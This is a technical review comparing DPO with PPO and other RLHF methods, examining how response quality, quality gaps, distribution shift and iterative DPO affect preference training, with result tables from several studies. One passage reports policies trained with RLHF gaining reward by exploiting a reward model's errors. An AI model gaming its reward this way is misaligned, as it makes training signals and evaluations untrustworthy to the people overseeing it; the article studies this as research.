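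In an earlier version of the paper, based on three runs, the SFT model averaged −2.95 on the test prompts. Training raised this to −2.31 with DPO and −1.49 with PPO, apparently on the high dataset. The chart in that version rescaled each method's gain to 1, which made DPO look more fragile than it was. DPO gained only 0.64 points and PPO 1.46, so an identical loss of 0.2 points would have appeared as a 31% fall for DPO and a 14% fall for PPO.

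PPO's large lead had disappeared by the published version, but the pattern across the two datasets remained. This makes the pattern slightly more credible, but it also suggests giving little weight to which method scored higher.

Even with five runs, noise could hide a small decline in PPO. Showing that DPO is *more* sensitive requires a drop for DPO that is reliably larger than PPO's, not just a clear drop for DPO and no clear drop for PPO. The difference between two noisy drops is also noisier than either drop alone. The team reports averages with standard errors, which show roughly how precise each average is but don't directly test that difference.

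Running both methods on the low dataset alone would have helped. Moving from high to mix lowers the average score of the chosen responses by 0.60 points, and moving from high to low would have doubled that drop. If PPO's performance had stayed flat there too, the case for its resilience would be much stronger. Because the experiment compared only two levels of quality, PPO might still tolerate a moderate amount of weaker text but suffer when all of it is weaker.

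### Text quality was not the only difference

The quality gap also shrinks, from 1.84 points in high to 1.43 in mix. DPO's decline could come from the weaker chosen responses, the narrower gap, or both. If the chosen responses are the problem, a dataset builder needs better answers, which may be expensive, but if the gap is the problem, pairing the existing answers with worse ones might be enough.

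The rejected responses also differ between the datasets because of how the team drew the pairs. In the low dataset, the rejected response is always the worse of two samples. In the high dataset, it is one of the 15 samples that remain after the best of 16 is removed. Removing the best sample lowers the average only slightly, from −2.67 to (16 × −2.67 + 0.95) / 15, or about −2.78, which is close to the reported −2.79. The high dataset therefore has better rejected responses than the low one, by about 0.4 points.

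A workshop poster by Morimura and colleagues describes the mix dataset slightly differently, as the high dataset with half its chosen responses replaced by low-quality ones. That change would still have narrowed the gap, but it would have left the rejected responses the same, and the published scores show that they changed too.

The team could have separated text quality from the score gap using the responses it already had. Each prompt in "high" came with 16 scored candidates. The team could have built one dataset by pairing the best candidate with one scoring about a point lower, and another by pairing a middling candidate with one scoring about a point lower. Both datasets would have had correct labels, on-policy text and the same gap.

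The numbers in the earlier version count against one explanation for DPO's decline, that DPO stops improving once it is as good as its chosen responses. The chosen responses in the high dataset score 1.72 points above the SFT model's average, and those in the mix dataset score 1.12 above it, but DPO gained only 0.64. The prompts behind these figures differ, so the comparison is rough, but DPO seems to have finished well short of the chosen responses in either dataset.

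The DPO objective doesn't require a decline either. The labels always match the gold scores, so with unlimited pairs and a fully flexible policy, DPO would move towards the highest-scoring responses whichever dataset supplied the pairs. But the experiment measures how much a small model learns from a limited dataset of about 20,000 prompts. DPO may benefit more from a pair from high because the chosen response shows the model's best writing rather than just its slightly better writing.

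This would also make PPO's result less surprising. A reward model only ranks responses, and it may even learn finer distinctions from the closer pairs in the low dataset than from the easy comparisons in the high one. The mix dataset could then help the reward model about as much as the high dataset, because half of it has better examples and the other half has harder comparisons. One could test this directly by training a reward model on each dataset and measuring how often it ranks new pairs the same way as the gold model, particularly pairs of good responses.

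### Whether PPO had a fair trial

Morimura and colleagues write that they chose their training settings to optimise DPO's performance. PPO has more settings to get wrong, and poor tuning could make it look less sensitive to text quality than it is. For example, if its learning rate were too low, or its small reward model could learn only crude distinctions, PPO would make the same limited progress on both datasets, despite the better text in one. Raheja and Pochhi cite work by Xu and colleagues in which PPO beat DPO after careful tuning, so a PPO run that only matches DPO may have had room to improve.

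Weak tuning is still a plausible partial explanation for PPO's result, but it may not be a sufficient one. In the earlier version, PPO gained more than twice as much as DPO, which a badly handicapped method wouldn't do. The team also changed PPO's settings between versions, from three passes through the data, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ in one draft to eight passes, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the final version. PPO's result was flat throughout, so it probably wasn't caused by one particular configuration.

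The length of training could matter as much as the tuning. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with RLHF on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. Its RLHF runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. As DPO moved the policy further from the reference model, its win rate against that model rose and then fell, even though the policy kept getting better at ranking pairs it hadn't trained on. RLHF's win rate rose throughout the range tested. When both policies were close to the reference model, however, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

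He and colleagues link DPO's early lead to learning from real human labels instead of a reward model's predictions, and its later decline to its fixed set of texts, which become less relevant as the policy changes. The rising RLHF curve doesn't show that the reward model's predictions were accurate. As He and colleagues point out, errors in the reward model can limit how much the policy improves without ever making it worse.

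This implies that the gap between DPO and RLHF in the CyberAgent experiment depends on when training stops. The team ran DPO for eight passes in every case to make sure that training had converged. If DPO peaks earlier on weaker data, which nobody seems to have tested, eight passes could be about right for the "high" data and too many for the "mix" data. Some of DPO's apparent sensitivity to text quality would then come from training too long. Comparing the runs at their best checkpoints, chosen on a separate set of prompts, or at equal KL divergence would test this.

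### One judge, short answers and small models

Grading with the same gold reward model that built the datasets is a particular problem when one dataset uses the best of 16 responses. The top-scoring response gets its score partly from real quality and partly from the gold model's errors, and the part due to errors tends to grow with the number of candidates. DPO trains directly on these responses, so its better score on high could partly reflect imitation of text that the gold model overrates. PPO's policy learns these errors only to the extent that a 70-million-parameter reward model has learned them. Grading the four sets of trained models with a different judge would show how much this matters.

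Responses were limited to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so neither method could raise its score much by padding its answers. But 50 words are too few for many instructions, and the result may not carry over to long answers. A long answer can be good in some places and poor in others, and DPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole text together.

The experiment's most serious limitation is probably the size of its models. The policy has 160 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the 8-billion-parameter models common in later preference-training studies. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, a limited policy favours RLHF and a limited reward model favours DPO. Both models here are very small, so we can't tell from that analysis which method should do better at this scale, only that the result could change with larger models.

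When Morimura and colleagues trained the somewhat larger 1.4-billion-parameter model with DPO, it again did worse on mix than on high. They didn't run PPO on that model, so this result confirms that DPO is sensitive to data quality but not that it is more sensitive than RLHF. Their poster lists comparisons with other RLHF methods, particularly on larger models, as future work.

### No direct replication so far

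No published study appears to have repeated the test with both methods on a larger model, but later papers cite its conclusion as an established finding. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) repeat it in their review of earlier work in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Their own experiment improves the chosen responses for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model but doesn't test RLHF. Pan and colleagues also repeat the claim, citing the CyberAgent paper and two others, and their data-quality experiments also use DPO. Such studies can show that better text helps DPO, but not that it helps DPO more than it would help PPO.

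*Ultra-DPO* has the opposite limitation, since it runs both methods but doesn't vary text quality. In principle, it would be straightforward to combine the two designs by running DPO and RLHF, each with its own tuning, on datasets that differ in text quality but have the same gap. Cost may be one reason nobody has done this. Raheja and Pochhi put PPO's training cost at four to eight times that of the simpler methods, and every additional level of text quality would need its own reward model and PPO runs.

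## DPO and PPO trained on the same five datasets

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained models with both DPO and PPO on five public datasets, as part of a general comparison of training choices. Their model was about 80 times the size of the CyberAgent policy. PPO performed slightly better than DPO on every dataset, but the choice of dataset mattered as much for PPO as for DPO.

### The same pairs for both methods

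The policy was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 already trained with SFT. For each dataset, the pairs used for DPO also trained PPO's reward model, which was the same size as the policy, and PPO trained the policy on the prompts from those pairs. The larger datasets were cut to 60,908 pairs each to save computing. Chatbot Arena had only 20,465 pairs.

This comparison was fairer to PPO than the CyberAgent experiment was. The team tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and chose a β of 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories. Few of these benchmarks are graded by the same judge that labelled the training data. The clearest overlap is GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback and grades AlpacaEval.

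The scores below are averages over the six categories, out of 100. Before preference training, the model scored 56.8.

| Dataset | Where the pairs come from | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Volunteers comparing two chatbots' answers | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | Posts on question-and-answer sites, ranked by votes | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
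| Nectar | Synthetic | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Answers from 17 models, scored by GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead is 0.7 points, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. It also held on a newer base model, Llama 3 8B, where UltraFeedback took DPO to 64.1 and PPO to 64.9. (The accompanying text has DPO ahead, apparently by mistake.)

### The choice of dataset mattered equally

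PPO scores higher than DPO on both the worst and the best of the five datasets, but it appears about equally sensitive to data quality. Its lead is 1.2 points on both datasets, and it should be larger on the worst one if DPO depended more on good data. Both methods gain 6.3 points from the worst dataset to the best. Their standard deviations across all five datasets are also nearly the same, at 2.3 points for DPO and 2.4 for PPO.

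The exact match in spread is partly luck. Without UltraFeedback, the spread would be 3.7 points for DPO and 2.8 for PPO, making DPO look more sensitive. Without Chatbot Arena, it would be 4.3 for DPO and 4.9 for PPO, making PPO look more sensitive. The scores are also noisy. The same PPO setup on UltraFeedback scores 61.7 elsewhere in the paper instead of 62.2, so leads of 0.1 and 0.3 are weak evidence of a real difference. With only five datasets, a modest difference in sensitivity could easily go undetected, though a large one probably would not.

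The averages also hide differences between categories. The next table shows the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring datasets in each category.

| Category | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 26.1 | 13.4 |
| Truthfulness | 13.1 | 17.3 |
| Coding | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Instruction following | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Reasoning | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The spread in the safety row is almost entirely due to Chatbot Arena, which lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, both methods learned that preference, DPO more thoroughly, and better-written answers wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. Averaged over the other five categories, the spread is 5.2 points for DPO and 6.1 for PPO.

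The coding scores are better evidence that DPO is the more fragile method. DPO lowered them on three of the five datasets, with the largest drop on Nectar, from 45.1 to 39.0. PPO raised them slightly on all five. But on Nectar, DPO also raised truthfulness by 11.5 points, compared with 3.5 for PPO, so DPO may simply have changed the model more. Its settings would encourage larger changes. Its β was five times smaller than PPO's, which at the theoretical optimum makes the differences in log-probability ratios five times larger, and it made three passes through the data while PPO made one.

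### Five datasets are not five levels of text quality

The comparison is useful for judging whole datasets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of text quality. The datasets also differ in their prompts, labels and subject matter, and the team didn't score all the responses on a common scale. StackExchange might do worse than UltraFeedback because its answers are worse, because votes don't measure quality well, or because its questions have little to do with the benchmarks.

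*PLC-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting preference labels, describes HH-RLHF as naturally noisy, with older responses, and Nectar as comparatively clean. If DPO needed clean data more than PPO did, PPO should have led by more on HH-RLHF than on Nectar. Its lead was smaller on HH-RLHF, at 0.1 points compared with 0.3 on Nectar, but both leads are within the noise.

The team's choice of datasets could make DPO look more robust than it is. They first ran DPO alone on 14 datasets. For the comparison with PPO, they took the best one from each type of source, the second-best overall, and Chatbot Arena 2023. They did not run PPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena collection, where DPO had its worst result, 51.5. The comparison therefore includes few datasets on which DPO does badly.

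PPO's 6.3-point spread may overstate how much the preference pairs matter to it, because its training prompts changed along with the pairs. In a separate test, the team kept the UltraFeedback prompts and changed only the reward model's training data, from UltraFeedback alone to about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. The reward model's score on a standard test rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. This suggests that PPO is fairly insensitive to the reward model's data when the prompts stay the same, although the mixture still contained UltraFeedback. To find out how much of the 6.3 points comes from the pairs, one could train a reward model on each of the five datasets and run PPO with each model on the same prompts.

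### A similar comparison in Chinese

A later study, *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), has much the same limits but covers more models. The team started with five base models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, each fine-tuned in two ways, and trained the resulting ten models with both DPO and PPO on three Chinese preference datasets. People ranked the responses in Huozi-RLHF, and AI models ranked those in Chinese-DPO-Pairs and the team's own TaP dataset.

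Two judge models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, graded the results on two benchmarks, each on a ten-point scale. For each starting model, one can take the gap between its best and worst dataset. Averaged over the ten models, the gaps are:

| Benchmark | Judge | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| AlignBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MT-Bench-zh | GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.39 |
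| MT-Bench-zh | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

DPO looks more sensitive in three of the four rows. The exception is GPT-4o's scoring of AlignBench, the team's test set, where PPO has the wider gap between the best and worst datasets for all ten models. Some of that may be noise, since erratic scores also widen the gap. Averaging each dataset's scores over the ten models before comparing datasets reduces PPO's gap to 0.58, against 0.49 for DPO. DeepSeek-V3's scores on the same benchmark still show a wider gap for DPO, so which method looks more sensitive depends on the judge.

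These datasets differ in much more than text quality. The average response has 216 tokens in Huozi-RLHF, 402 in Chinese-DPO-Pairs and 983 in TaP. TaP usually produced the best models with both methods, perhaps partly because judges favor long answers. Jin and colleagues say the reasons for its strong performance remain poorly understood.

### Responses from strong, middle and weak models

An appendix to the 2024 study comes closer to isolating the effect of text quality, though only for DPO. UltraFeedback contains answers from 17 models, which Ivison and colleagues sorted into three groups by the average score GPT-4 had given each model's answers. The strong group included GPT-4 itself (4.50 out of 5), and the middle group included Llama 2 70B Chat (3.91). The lowest-scoring model in the weak group was Falcon 40B Instruct (2.57).

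The team then built a dataset of 10,000 prompts for each group, using only answers from that group's models. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen response, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected response. All three datasets drew prompts from the same collection and used the same annotator.

After DPO, the average score was 57.3 with the strong group's answers, 58.1 with the middle group's and 57.5 with the weak group's. Pairs written by models such as Alpaca 7B and Pythia 12B were about as useful as pairs written by models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Models trained on the strong group's answers scored 1.4 points higher on instruction following than those trained on the weak group's, but 1.6 points lower on truthfulness.

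Ivison and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's preference annotations matter more than the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Another of their results gives some support to the claim that annotations matter. On the full UltraFeedback dataset, DPO reached 61.0 when preferences came from the average of GPT-4's scores for separate aspects of each answer, and 60.3 when they came from its single overall score. But this 0.7-point difference is no larger than the 0.8-point spread between the three groups. These results are stronger evidence that generator strength had little effect than that annotations had a larger one.

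Even the weaker conclusion needs some caution, because training on the small datasets barely changed the model. The full UltraFeedback dataset raised the model's average score by 4.2 points, while the three subsets raised it by 0.5 to 1.3 points. When training has so little effect, even a real difference in the usefulness of the texts will look small.

Differences in the quality gap between paired answers may also have hidden an effect of text quality. The strong group's models have similar average scores, all between 4.12 and 4.50, so their paired answers were probably close in quality. The weak group's averages span at least 0.8 points, so its pairs probably had wider gaps. Training on better text with a narrow gap could then work about as well as training on worse text with a wide one. Pan and colleagues later varied the quality of the chosen responses more directly.

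The starting model also matters. The weak group's best answers may not have been far below what a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023 could write, so imitating them would have done it little harm, but could harm a stronger model more. The team also didn't run PPO on these subsets.

### How later papers cite the study

Later papers draw different conclusions from this experiment, and its tables support some better than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, cites it as evidence that RLHF can outperform DPO when PPO is well tuned. That is a fair reading, since the team tuned PPO and it scored higher than DPO on all five datasets.

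DPO came closest to PPO on HH-RLHF, which has noisy, older responses, and trailed by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets. These scores don't fit well with Raheja and Pochhi's claim that the study shows DPO can match PPO when the preference data is good. Raheja and Pochhi also say their coverage theorem predicts that DPO will win when data is diverse, but PPO won on UltraFeedback, whose prompts Ivison and colleagues describe as diverse.

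Raheja and Pochhi also conclude that data quality matters more than the choice of algorithm, and contrast an 8% improvement from better data with a 2.5% improvement from using PPO. These figures aren't comparable, because the first measures gains over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the second is PPO's largest gain over DPO in mathematics. A fairer comparison uses the overall averages, where changing the dataset moves the score by up to 6.3 points and changing the method by at most 1.2. Their conclusion therefore holds if "data quality" means everything that distinguishes one dataset from another, but the comparison doesn't show that the quality of the response texts alone matters that much.

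Kim and colleagues list the study, along with the CyberAgent paper, among the evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO. The coding scores could support this, as could the safety scores if the volunteers' preferences count as a quality problem, but the overall averages do not. They also cite the same group of papers for the claim that selecting high-quality samples improves DPO. DPO's scores vary widely across datasets, which is at least consistent with that claim.

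*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (February 2025) describes DPO's greater sensitivity as "widely acknowledged". The paper gives the usual explanation, that a reward model generalises beyond its training pairs. It adds that DPO's updates, unlike PPO's, don't take into account how probable each response is under the policy, which makes them more scattered and noisier. According to one of its theorems, small disturbances to the rewards behind the preferences affect DPO more than PPO. The argument concerns label accuracy, so it doesn't imply that correctly labelled pairs of weak answers will hurt DPO more than PPO.

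## When the responses come from an older or different model

HH-RLHF (also called Anthropic-HH), Anthropic's 2022 dialogue dataset, contains about 170,000 comparisons between answers written by language models of that period. Researchers still use it in 2026, often to train models that can write much better answers. In the CyberAgent experiment, the weaker texts came from the policy itself, but weaker texts from an older or different model can also be unlike anything the policy would write.

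Distribution shift is a mismatch between the texts a model learns from and the texts it now produces. It is separate from poor quality, since a model may itself write a poor answer like "Boil it for a few minutes" but be unlikely to write the good answer found in a cookbook. Many HH-RLHF responses are probably both poor and unlike what a modern model writes, so a bad DPO result on them doesn't show which problem caused it. Fixing poor quality requires better answers, while fixing distribution shift may only require answers that the current model wrote.

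### Why unfamiliar text could hurt DPO

If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.3, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². Even if DPO made it a billion times more likely, no one would ever see it. A response the model wrote itself is also improbable as an exact text, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if each token has a probability of 0.8. But the model writes many close variants of that response, and training on it changes their probabilities too. With unfamiliar text, DPO improves the answers people see only if its effects carry over to how the model usually writes.

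RLHF has the same mismatch, because its reward model is trained on old text and then scores new text. Which method the mismatch harms more depends on whether the reward model's scores carry over to new text better than DPO's changes to the policy do.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO has the bigger problem. They prove that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that RLHF can't produce. In their example, the reference model writes A half the time, B half the time and C never, and the data contains only one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once B's probability is zero. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although nothing in the data favours C. RLHF can't produce this policy because it multiplies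 each response's starting probability, and C's is zero.

The proof depends on that zero, but a language model normally gives every text at least a tiny probability. A reward model that badly overrated C could then lead RLHF to the same policy. A small simulation by Xu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight responses, is better evidence of a practical difference. In it, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

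With real language models, Xu and colleagues found that DPO on a safety dataset improved when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the data. They also compared DPO with PPO on HH-RLHF. In their results, which Zeng and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with 28% ties. The comparison doesn't show whether DPO did worse because the text in the dataset was poor or because it was unlike the model's own outputs.

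### A 2024 test of the two explanations

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the two explanations more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO that pushes the chosen response's lead towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger leads. In the offline version, the policy trained on a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, it trained on its own new responses, ranked by a preference model fitted to the same pairs. Both versions used the same loss, so this is a cleaner comparison than DPO against PPO.

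Online training reached a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets, including the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. The advantage was larger on helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

One hypothesis for why offline training underperforms online training is that the responses in the offline dataset are poor. The preference model learns from those same responses, so the hypothesis holds only if policies are more sensitive to poor text than preference models are. In experiments, text quality alone did not convincingly explain the gap. Offline training did improve when the data came from a source close to the starting policy.

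This suggests that unfamiliar text is the bigger problem, though quality may also have some effect. Tang and colleagues used T5 models, an older family from Google, and note that newer models might behave differently.

### Good answers from an unfamiliar model

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) includes a case in which the text was good but came from a different model. The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF and replaced the responses. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children, and these became the chosen responses. The rejected responses came from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. The researchers used these pairs to train both that model and Google's Gemma 3 4B with DPO. For Gemma, both responses in each pair came from other models.

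The team also trained both models with reinforcement learning on what it calls a direct reward. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, rated each new answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the average of the two ratings set the reward. The training algorithm was GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses (four in this case), and GRPO turns each response's score r into an advantage:

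advantage = (r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. PPO trains an additional network to estimate the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average score. In GRPO, four answers with scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4.

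Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model with the original instruction-tuned model in 800 cases. The win rates below leave out ties, so 50% means no improvement.

| Starting model | Training | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SFT on the GPT-5.1 answers | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Original | DPO | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Original | Direct reward | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| After SFT | DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
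| After SFT | Direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |

Starting from the original models, training with the direct reward worked far better than DPO. This shows that both models could improve on these prompts by learning from their own outputs, given a capable scorer. It doesn't compare DPO with RLHF, because the direct reward used no preference pairs, and it can't show how well the models would have learned from a reward model trained on the same pairs or on the 2022 responses.

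SFT on the same GPT-5.1 answers took Qwen to 79.0%, so poor text doesn't explain DPO's failure here. DPO may have failed because the text was unfamiliar to the models or because the training was too weak. The DPO runs made one pass through the data with β at 0.5, well above the usual range of 0.03 to 0.1, while the direct-reward runs made five passes at five times the learning rate. Ties made up 43% of the comparisons for Qwen and 63% for Gemma, which suggests DPO had changed the models very little.

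SFT alone accounts for most of DPO's jump from 46.9% to 82.0% on Qwen, so the jump doesn't show that familiarity matters, even though SFT had taught the model to write like GPT-5.1. DPO after SFT added 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Gemma, and for both models the 95% confidence intervals with and without DPO overlap.

After SFT, the better method depended on the model. The direct reward raised Gemma's win rate by 26 points but lowered Qwen's by 5. Qwen's win rate may have fallen because the judge applied different standards to answers for adults and answers for children, while the direct reward used the same two rating prompts for both.

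### DPO and RLHF on the 2022 responses

The November 2026 comparison by He and colleagues, discussed earlier, used the original HH-RLHF responses. DPO led at small KL divergences but then declined, while RLHF kept improving.

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, had first gone through SFT on HH-RLHF's chosen responses, so it started out writing much like the data. Training then made its writing less like the data, which fits the idea that distribution shift caused DPO's decline. But as the policy improved, the old responses also became worse relative to its own. The distribution shift and the quality gap grew together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

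DPO's decline also matters less when each method uses its best settings. In the team's compute comparison run, DPO peaked at 84.7% and finished at 84.4%. DPO took 19 GPU-hours, compared with 31 for GRPO and 58 for PPO. The next table shows win rates against the SFT model on three datasets, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Preference data | Text used for SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
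| HH-RLHF | The chosen responses in HH-RLHF | 84.3% | 81.6% | 80.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraChat, a separate dataset | 69.1% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Tülu 3's SFT data | 65.8% | 62.6% | Not reported |

DPO did slightly better than RLHF on HH-RLHF, which has older, poorer text, and worse on UltraFeedback, which has newer responses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if old, poor text hurt DPO more than RLHF. Familiarity could explain the result, because the model's SFT data included HH-RLHF's responses but not UltraFeedback's. However, DPO also beat GRPO on HelpSteer3, whose responses weren't in the SFT data, so familiarity doesn't explain all three results.

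The ranking on HH-RLHF also depends on the judge. Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate reward model, scored GRPO's answers 8.2 on average, PPO's 7.8 and DPO's 6.6. A high win rate on this dataset is a modest achievement by 2026 standards, because the comparison is with a model trained to imitate answers from 2022.

### Judging new responses after training on old ones

RLHF can work with old text only if its reward model still gives useful scores to new text. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (September 2026). They kept HH-RLHF's texts and relabeled the pairs with a gold reward model. Starting from the same Pythia model, they then trained an explicit preference model, which is a reward model with its own scoring layer, and a DPO policy, whose implicit reward can also rank responses.

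For each test prompt, the team generated 2 to 16 new responses and used each model to pick the best and worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every group size. This agrees with the 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues mentioned earlier, and supports the idea that RLHF works better than DPO when the training responses are old.

The likely reason is that the explicit model has less freedom to fit noise. Its scoring layer reduces a response to one number using a single set of weights. The implicit reward sums the log-probability ratios of every token and uses a much larger output layer, which has a set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. When the team flipped labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise them, while the explicit model's accuracy stayed at chance.

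The test may favour the explicit model somewhat, because the gold model that defines the right answer is also a reward model trained on HH-RLHF pairs. A study by He and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as an independent judge and also found the implicit reward weak on new text. The implicit reward agreed with the judge on 60.3% of pairs of newly generated responses early in training and on 54.6% after one pass through the data. The pairs may also have become harder to rank as training went on, and the researchers report no comparable figure for a separate reward model.

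A reward model trained on old text can also mislead the policy. In He and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with RLHF eventually moved so far from the reference model that their implicit rewards disagreed with most held-out human labels. The team takes this as a sign that the policies gained some of their reward by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### Replacing the old responses with new ones

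Iterative DPO tries to avoid distribution shift by generating new pairs during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train an explicit preference model on the original pairs.
2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt in a new batch.
3. Use the preference model to pick the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated policy.

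Online DPO does the same thing continuously, usually with two new responses per prompt. (Less thorough versions mix some on-policy responses into the old data, or keep the chosen responses fixed and generate only the rejected ones.)

Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO for three rounds, with eight responses per prompt. They used the gold reward model to compare the results with the SFT model's answers and with the dataset's chosen responses. Their own method, DP3O, kept the old responses but partly replaced the either-or labels with the explicit preference model's probabilities, such as an 80% chance that the chosen response is better.

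| Training | Texts | Win rate against the SFT model | Win rate against the chosen responses | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Old | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | Old | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | New | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours |

Ordinary DPO did slightly worse than the old chosen responses, while iterative DPO clearly beat them. DP3O closed about 70% of the gap between the two methods when judged against the SFT model and 40% when judged against the chosen responses. It used no new text, so a good part of DPO's shortfall came from how it learned from the labels. The rest could be due to poor text or unfamiliar text. Iterative DPO changes both at once, because its new responses come from the current policy and get better as the policy improves.

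Zhang and colleagues didn't run RLHF, but He and colleagues compared it with online DPO. Both methods train on the policy's own responses and use a reward model trained on the old pairs. They differ mainly in that online DPO uses only which response scored higher, while RLHF also uses the size of the difference. He and colleagues argue that the two objectives converge as the policy generates more responses. Their proof assumes that every possible pair of those responses gets equal weight, which real training only approximates.

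Online DPO, which samples new responses, removed nearly all of the difference between DPO and RLHF on HH-RLHF but very little of it on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, online DPO and RLHF had nearly the same rewards at similar KL divergences, and their best win rates were also close, at 81.7% for online DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO. On UltraFeedback, online DPO reached only 68.9%, about the same as ordinary DPO and well below GRPO's 74.2%.

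On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO scored higher than online DPO (84.3% against 81.7%), which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. The grading may explain this. Zhang and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and grade the answers, so the preference model learned the grader's own preferences. He and colleagues trained their reward model on human labels but used GPT-5.2 as the judge, so any difference between those human preferences and the judge's would have counted against online DPO.

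Iterative DPO also depends heavily on accurate labels, which is a concern with human-labelled datasets such as HH-RLHF. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, iterative DPO's lead over ordinary DPO in win rate against the SFT model shrank from 5.7 points to 1.3. With 45% flipped, ordinary DPO still won 52.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, while iterative DPO won 24.4% after one round and 16.8% after three.

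## Varying the chosen and the rejected response separately

Iterative DPO replaces both responses in a pair, so its gains don't show which response mattered. In 2025, Pan and colleagues trained a series of DPO models, varying only the chosen or only the rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised chat performance a lot, while changing the rejected responses had much less effect. Another 2025 study concluded that the choice of rejected response is critical, but the two studies disagree less in their results than in their conclusions.

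### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT but before preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They gathered responses from several sources, including Mistral models, and scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Each prompt had five responses, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, the average scores for these tiers were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54.

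Each DPO dataset pairs two of the tiers. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Gap, Open Assistant 2 | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 1.0 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 3.2 | 17.4 |
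| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 2.3 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 1.8 | 19.6 |

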